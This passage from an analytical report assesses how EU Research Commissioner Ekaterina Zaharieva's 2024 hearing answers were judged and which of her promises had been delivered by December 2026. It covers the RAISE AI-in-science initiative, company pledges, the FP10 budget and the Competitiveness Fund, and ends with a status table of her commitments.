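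The gigafactory money is more than five times the pilot's grants. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the gigafactory plan had stalled by November 2026. Researchers can still use the AI Factories, but most of the money announced alongside RAISE was for access to machines that the EU had made little progress in building. The €600 million also conflicts somewhat with Zaharieva's statement to Niinistö at the hearing that governments should stop using the research programme as a "savings account" for new priorities, although this money is at least meant to buy something that researchers need.

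**Data** is harder to judge. Europe has excellent scientific databases, but incompatible formats, barriers to sharing and privacy concerns keep researchers from making full use of them. The European Commission planned "Data Labs" inside the AI Factories to clean and connect datasets, and asked the RAISE networks to identify what was missing. On 15 October 2026 the Commission also had a new website, the RAISE Hub. *RAISE Hub* (2026), from EGI, a federation that provides computing for research, describes it as a single place to find people, data, computing power and expertise. The hub should save researchers time, but as a directory it cannot make databases compatible or settle who may use them.

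The doctoral networks should improve **skills**, although new students need several years to finish. The strategy also identified a need for research engineers, who build the software, and data stewards, who look after the data. Neither group follows the usual academic career path. For working scientists, the Commission issued its most extensive revision yet of its guidelines on using generative AI responsibly, at a summit in Dublin in October 2026.

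### Company pledges

The Commission also used the Dublin summit to seek resources from outside the EU budget. CDE Universitat de València (2026), a European documentation centre, traced the announcement to a press release of 15 October in which the Commission called the donors "enablers" of AI in science. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) named the first seven: the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind. They can offer money, computing capacity, access to advanced models, software licences, data, training or fellowships. Each must show sustained support for AI in science beyond its direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the pledges every year.

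The pledges are the clearest result so far of the public-private collaboration that Zaharieva promised in writing. CERN and Mistral, a French AI company, also announced a partnership to build what the Commission described as the largest foundation model in physics. The Brussels Times reported no total value for the pledges, which makes them hard to compare with similar efforts elsewhere. A week earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were giving $2.4 billion in AI credits to the Genesis Mission, an American programme for AI in science. That is roughly 20 times the RAISE pilot's grants, but companies set the price of their own credits, so the donation may cost them much less.

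The pledges may also undermine the independence Geese wanted, because Nvidia is American and Google DeepMind has an American owner. The European Commission had itself warned that researchers who turn to private providers for computing can become locked in to proprietary models from foreign companies. Such lock-in often starts with free access. The yearly review could guard against this if it checks whether researchers can take their data and models elsewhere when a pledge ends.

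### Speed and flexibility

Other critics at the Copenhagen summit doubted that Horizon Europe was the right instrument. Science|Business warned that some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029 because most of the calls belonged to the 2026–27 work programme. Thomas Riisgaard Hansen, who runs the Digital Research Centre Denmark, wished the money were available "tomorrow". Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said that projects already under way had set their plans before ChatGPT was released and had little freedom to change them.

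Zaharieva replied that she wanted to reform the programme so that scientists could change direction mid-project. This resembles the freedom she had proposed for EIC managers at the hearing. It would meet Kreshuk's objection but not Hansen's, since projects still wouldn't start until 2028. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, gave a different defence. He said the programme that starts in 2028 was meant to prepare for the next kind of AI, based on physics or other sciences, and not to chase the large language models of the day. That makes the slow timetable easier to accept, but only if the Commission has guessed correctly what comes next.

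Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association made a more basic criticism, calling RAISE "a process rather than a structure" and saying that some fields mainly lacked data, while others lacked computing power or talent. The networks for individual disciplines could address this, since each can ask for what its field lacks, but they will need money and computers to meet those needs.

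## How her answers were judged, and what had been delivered by late 2026

Zaharieva won the committee's approval the same day. The coordinators met in private about an hour after the hearing closed, and seven of the eight backed her. Maydell told the Bulgarian news agency BTA that only The Left refused (*European Parliament Greenlights Ekaterina Zaharieva for European Commissioner*, 2024).

### The formal verdict

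Budka reported the result in a letter that the European Parliament (2024) has published. He wrote that her written answers were satisfactory and that the coordinators had found her qualified by the required two-thirds majority. He also listed the commitments they had noted:

- the 3% target, and a larger and independent framework programme;
- a simpler current programme, easier access to funding, support for small companies, a strong scale-up strategy and more independence for the EIC;
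- follow-up to Parliament's position on freedom of research, gender equality, and action on the causes of the brain drain;
- Horizon Europe's climate spending target, and research under Euratom, the European nuclear energy community.

Budka's list has no dates, and its only number is the 3% target, which depends mostly on governments and companies. He left out the promises that would be easiest to check, such as the two-phase pilot in 2025 and the ERA Act by 2026.

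The Left explained its refusal in a minority view attached to the letter. Its members were not satisfied with Zaharieva's answers on dual-use research and Israel, and they feared that EU policies would keep widening the scientific gap between countries. The hearing record supports them on all these points. Zaharieva had left the question of dual use open, had not addressed Clausen's drone example and had agreed with Oliveira only in general terms.

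Their other objections are only partly justified. They found her climate commitments unsatisfactory. She had clearly accepted the 35% target but did not go beyond it, although Niinistö wanted her to. They also saw too little focus on small companies' access to funding. She mentioned small companies repeatedly and offered them simpler procedures, but she did not answer Stancanelli's question about whether she would set aside more money for them.

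The political groups disagreed about nuclear research. Zaharieva told Elena Donazzan, who spoke for the conservative ECR group, that she would propose extending the Euratom research programme to cover 2026 and 2027 and would keep supporting the European alliance on small modular reactors. She expected a nuclear skills initiative to start in early 2025. Donazzan immediately said she liked the answer, while The Left called the focus on nuclear research "worrying". Both groups were judging her policy, so their reactions are weak evidence of how well she knew the subject.

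Another reason the Left's refusal is weak evidence against her is that, according to Maydell, the group had not supported any candidate up to that point. The seven approvals are also weak evidence in her favour. Turek had called her nomination "deeply troubling", yet the coordinator of his Patriots group approved her the same day. Maydell said the coordinators were impressed by how concrete her answers were, but Maydell is a fellow Bulgarian from the same European political family. The vote shows that seven groups saw no reason to block her, but not whether her performance was excellent or only adequate.

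CULT's coordinators also found her qualified, in an opinion that concentrated on young researchers and the European university alliances, which are cross-border networks. Bogdan Zdrojewski, the committee's vice-chair, had asked her about the alliances, and she told him that they linked about 500 universities and needed more stable funding. She did not answer his question about whether Europe should replace the Bologna process, the 25-year-old system that aligned its university degrees.

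Later in November, MEPs elected the whole Commission by 370 votes (57% of those cast for or against) to 282, with 36 abstentions, according to the UK Research Office's *European Parliament elects Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation Ekaterina Zaharieva*. The result is very weak evidence of what MEPs thought of Zaharieva herself. The Left had fewer than 50 MEPs, so most of the 282 who voted against the Commission must have belonged to groups whose coordinators had approved her.

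### Verdicts from the research world

Smits, the former official who had pointed out Zaharieva's lack of experience in science, gave her seven out of ten. In Science|Business' *Zaharieva gets good marks from Brussels’ research bubble* (2024), he called her hearing "a solid interview" and said she had addressed the tasks in her mission letter clearly and convincingly, which is mainly praise for good preparation.

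Others thought she had gone beyond her preparation. Ehler saw "very personal handwriting" in her support for more self-government at bodies such as the EIC. Mattias Björnmalm, secretary general of the university association CESAER, said she did well when specific questions went beyond what the Commission's departments had prepared.

The verbatim record partly supports them. Her call to decentralise Pillars II and III was not in her written answers. At the end she set aside the five-minute closing speech that her team had written. She also explained in some detail why the Commission could not simply save JET, a large nuclear fusion experiment that was weeks from being dismantled. The United Kingdom had owned it since Brexit, had decided to stop paying for it and had chosen not to join the Euratom research programme.

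But good briefing can produce an answer like that one. Zaharieva had also met many of the MEPs in advance and knew several of their topics. She reminded Dario Tamburrano of The Left, for example, that they had already discussed his question about technical standards for 3D printing. The Left later singled out her reply as a good one. She was less sure when Mariateresa Vivaldini, an Italian conservative, asked for her position on new genetic techniques for crops. Zaharieva said she might not have understood everything, and that the decision lay with the Council.

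Some of the praise also came from people with an interest in her success. Ehler wanted a more independent EIC and belonged to her political family. Heitor, who called her "very well prepared", had led the report she repeatedly endorsed. University associations had little to gain from attacking their next Commissioner.

Dan Andrée, who represents three Stockholm universities in Brussels, disagreed with the idea behind her answer to Ehler. He said a council could not run Pillar II the way one runs the ERC, because collaborative research is "much more complicated". He preferred an advisory board that included industry and others. Thomas Jørgensen, who praised her warning about the "savings account", wanted more on the ERA Act. He asked how it would make a tangible difference to universities and researchers, since the EU had tried to solve the same problems before. At the hearing she had described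 minimum standards and better coordination, but not how she would win over governments that had resisted earlier attempts.

Palmowski and Deketelaere (2024), in *Clarity is urgently needed on the next EU research funding framework*, wrote that Zaharieva had impressed them, but complained that the two-minute limit had helped nominees avoid detail on difficult issues. They also wrote that she had acknowledged that FP10 would be open to dual-use research, but the record shows that she left the question open.

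### The unanswered question about the Competitiveness Fund

Deketelaere's main disappointment concerned the European Competitiveness Fund. A Commission memo leaked in October 2024 had revealed a plan to merge Horizon Europe and other programmes into one giant fund, which universities feared would favour products close to the market over early-stage research. Deketelaere told Science|Business that Ehler had hinted at the danger, that Zaharieva had avoided it and that "nobody picked up on this".

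He was wrong about the last point. The European Parliament's verbatim record shows that Stancanelli asked Zaharieva how she imagined the structure of the new fund, given the need to safeguard research money. This was the last of several questions he asked in his one minute of speaking time. Zaharieva said she would start with small companies and never got to the fund.

The two-minute limit does not explain this very well. Her reply to Stancanelli was 170 words long, while her answer to Ijabs under the same limit was about 275. So she had time for a sentence or two on the fund, but used it to repeat that the programme was too complicated for small firms.

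Deketelaere was right that nobody pursued the matter. Stancanelli had no right to a follow-up, and no other MEP returned to the fund, although Ecke gave up his own question to get an answer about the missions. Palmowski and Deketelaere later made the complaint more accurately, writing that MEPs "did not press her". By their account, MEPs also did not put the question to Stéphane Séjourné, the Executive Vice-President to whom she would report, although he spoke at length about the fund at his own hearing.

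Smits was less worried because the EU treaties require a framework programme, though that requirement doesn't protect the programme's control over its own priorities. Zaharieva could not have decided the matter alone, since the whole College of Commissioners agrees the budget proposal, but she could have told Stancanelli what she would argue for there.

### What happened to FP10

In July 2025 the Commission proposed keeping Horizon Europe as a separate programme from 2028 to 2034, with a "tight connection" to the new Competitiveness Fund. It suggested €175 billion for Horizon Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026) reported that the proposed Competitiveness Fund would total €234.3 billion and pool 14 existing funding instruments.

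The proposed €175 billion for research is 84% more than Horizon Europe's €95 billion, but inflation accounts for part of the rise. In 2025 prices, the proposal is worth about €155 billion. The Commission did propose the bigger budget Zaharieva had promised to fight for, though it was €25 billion below Ehler's minimum. It is hard to know how much of the increase she won herself, because von der Leyen had promised more research spending before the hearing.

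Her promise of independence is in more doubt. In *European university associations fear for funding of basic research*, Damiani reported objections that the European University Association (EUA) raised in September 2025. The EUA said that the "tight connection" raised serious concerns about the programme's autonomy. It also said that the Commission had created ambiguity about dual use by removing the clause that restricted the programme to civilian research. The Commission had therefore chosen the option that Zaharieva left open when Scuderi asked her to rule it out.

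The League of European Research Universities, which Deketelaere leads, argued that the EU treaties do not allow the Competitiveness Fund to pay for research at all. It also complained that only the ERC would explicitly fund basic research, with €31.5 billion over seven years, or 18% of the proposed programme. Nearly a year after the hearing, Deketelaere was still waiting for an answer to much the same question, and regretted that the Commission had not published its explanation of how the fund and the programme would connect.

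By September 2026, seven university and research associations were calling for FP10 to have a protected budget of at least €200 billion and first calls in January 2028, in EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026). They accepted that FP10 should connect "effectively" with the fund, provided each kept its autonomy and purpose.

Parliament's industry committee, where Ehler was now responsible for drafting the text on the programme, took a similar position on 10 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times, the committee backed €200 billion by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. It also wanted strong budget guarantees for the ERC and the EIC and warned against eroding their independence. *Parliament delivers on Draghi with €200bn Research Programme* (2026), published by Ehler's own EPP Group, still described the programme as "tightly connected" to the fund.

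The committee also proposed a council of at least 30 independent experts for collaborative research. It would advise on priorities and how to divide the money, and help draft calls for proposals. This would give experts a bigger role, as Zaharieva had told Ehler she wanted. But a council that mainly advises is closer to the board Andrée had in mind than to the ERC model she had recommended for Pillar II.

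Money remained the main obstacle. On the same day, the committee asked for €264.35 billion for the Competitiveness Fund, so its two requests together exceeded the Commission's proposals by about €55 billion. In June, the member states had agreed only a partial negotiating position on FP10 (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Το Συμβούλιο της ΕΕ συμφώνησε στη θέση του*). Talks with Parliament could not start until governments had a full mandate, including overall funding levels for the EU's long-term budget. The full Parliament also had to approve the committee's position. MEPs were still debating the long-term budget negotiations in late November, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) by EPRS, Parliament's research service. The finance ministers whom Zaharieva had promised to persuade therefore still had to make most of the decision.

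### Her promises in December 2026

The table covers FP10 and her other main promises outside AI. An item marked "unconfirmed" may well have been delivered.

| Promise | Promised date | Latest known status | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, independent FP10 | In time for 2028 | Proposed in July 2025, under negotiation | College, then Parliament and governments |
| 3% of GDP for research | "As soon as possible" | 2.3% at the hearing, later progress unconfirmed | Mostly governments and companies |
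| ERA Act | Proposal in 2026 "at the latest" | Still forthcoming in early September 2026, later status unconfirmed | College, then Parliament and governments |
| European Innovation Act | None | Proposed on 9 September 2026 | College, then Parliament and governments |
| 28th regime | Framework proposed in 2025 | Unconfirmed | Justice Commissioner and College, then Parliament and governments |
| Startup and scale-up strategy | "As quickly as possible" | Published | Zaharieva and the College |
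| Two-phase application pilot | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Mostly Zaharieva's departments |
| More blind evaluation | None | Unconfirmed | Mostly Zaharieva's departments |
| EIC reform | Improvements before the current programme ends in 2027 | Unconfirmed, with its future role under negotiation in FP10 | Zaharieva for management, Parliament and governments for the law |

The Innovation Act is the clearest new result on startups. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to fix funding gap for technology and research pioneers* (2026) described two of its parts. One would create a common EU method for valuing patents and other intellectual property, and a digital marketplace for buying and selling it. Startups often have little else to offer lenders as security. The Commission expected this part to generate €10.2 billion a year in extra finance, but that forecast depends on banks and investors trusting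 the valuations.

The other part would give public bodies a common procedure for buying research and development. Zaharieva had called better rules on innovative procurement "more important" when she refused Boeselager's 10% quota. According to ELTA's *EK siūlo naują Europos inovacijų aktą*, the Commission presented the act as a key initiative under its startup and scale-up strategy, so it had also produced the strategy promised earlier.

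Zaharieva gave Gonçalves a firmer deadline for the ERA Act, which a proposal by 31 December 2026 would meet. She and her departments largely control the drafting, so she would be more responsible for a late proposal than for a later refusal by governments. She is less responsible for the timing of the 28th regime because the justice Commissioner leads on it.

The two-phase pilot and blind evaluation are fairer tests of Zaharieva as a manager, because neither needs a new EU law. The pilot is the better test because she gave it a date and a measurable goal, whereas almost any further use of blind evaluation would count as keeping her word. At the EIC, she can give programme managers more freedom within the existing rules, and she has until the end of 2027 to show that this works.
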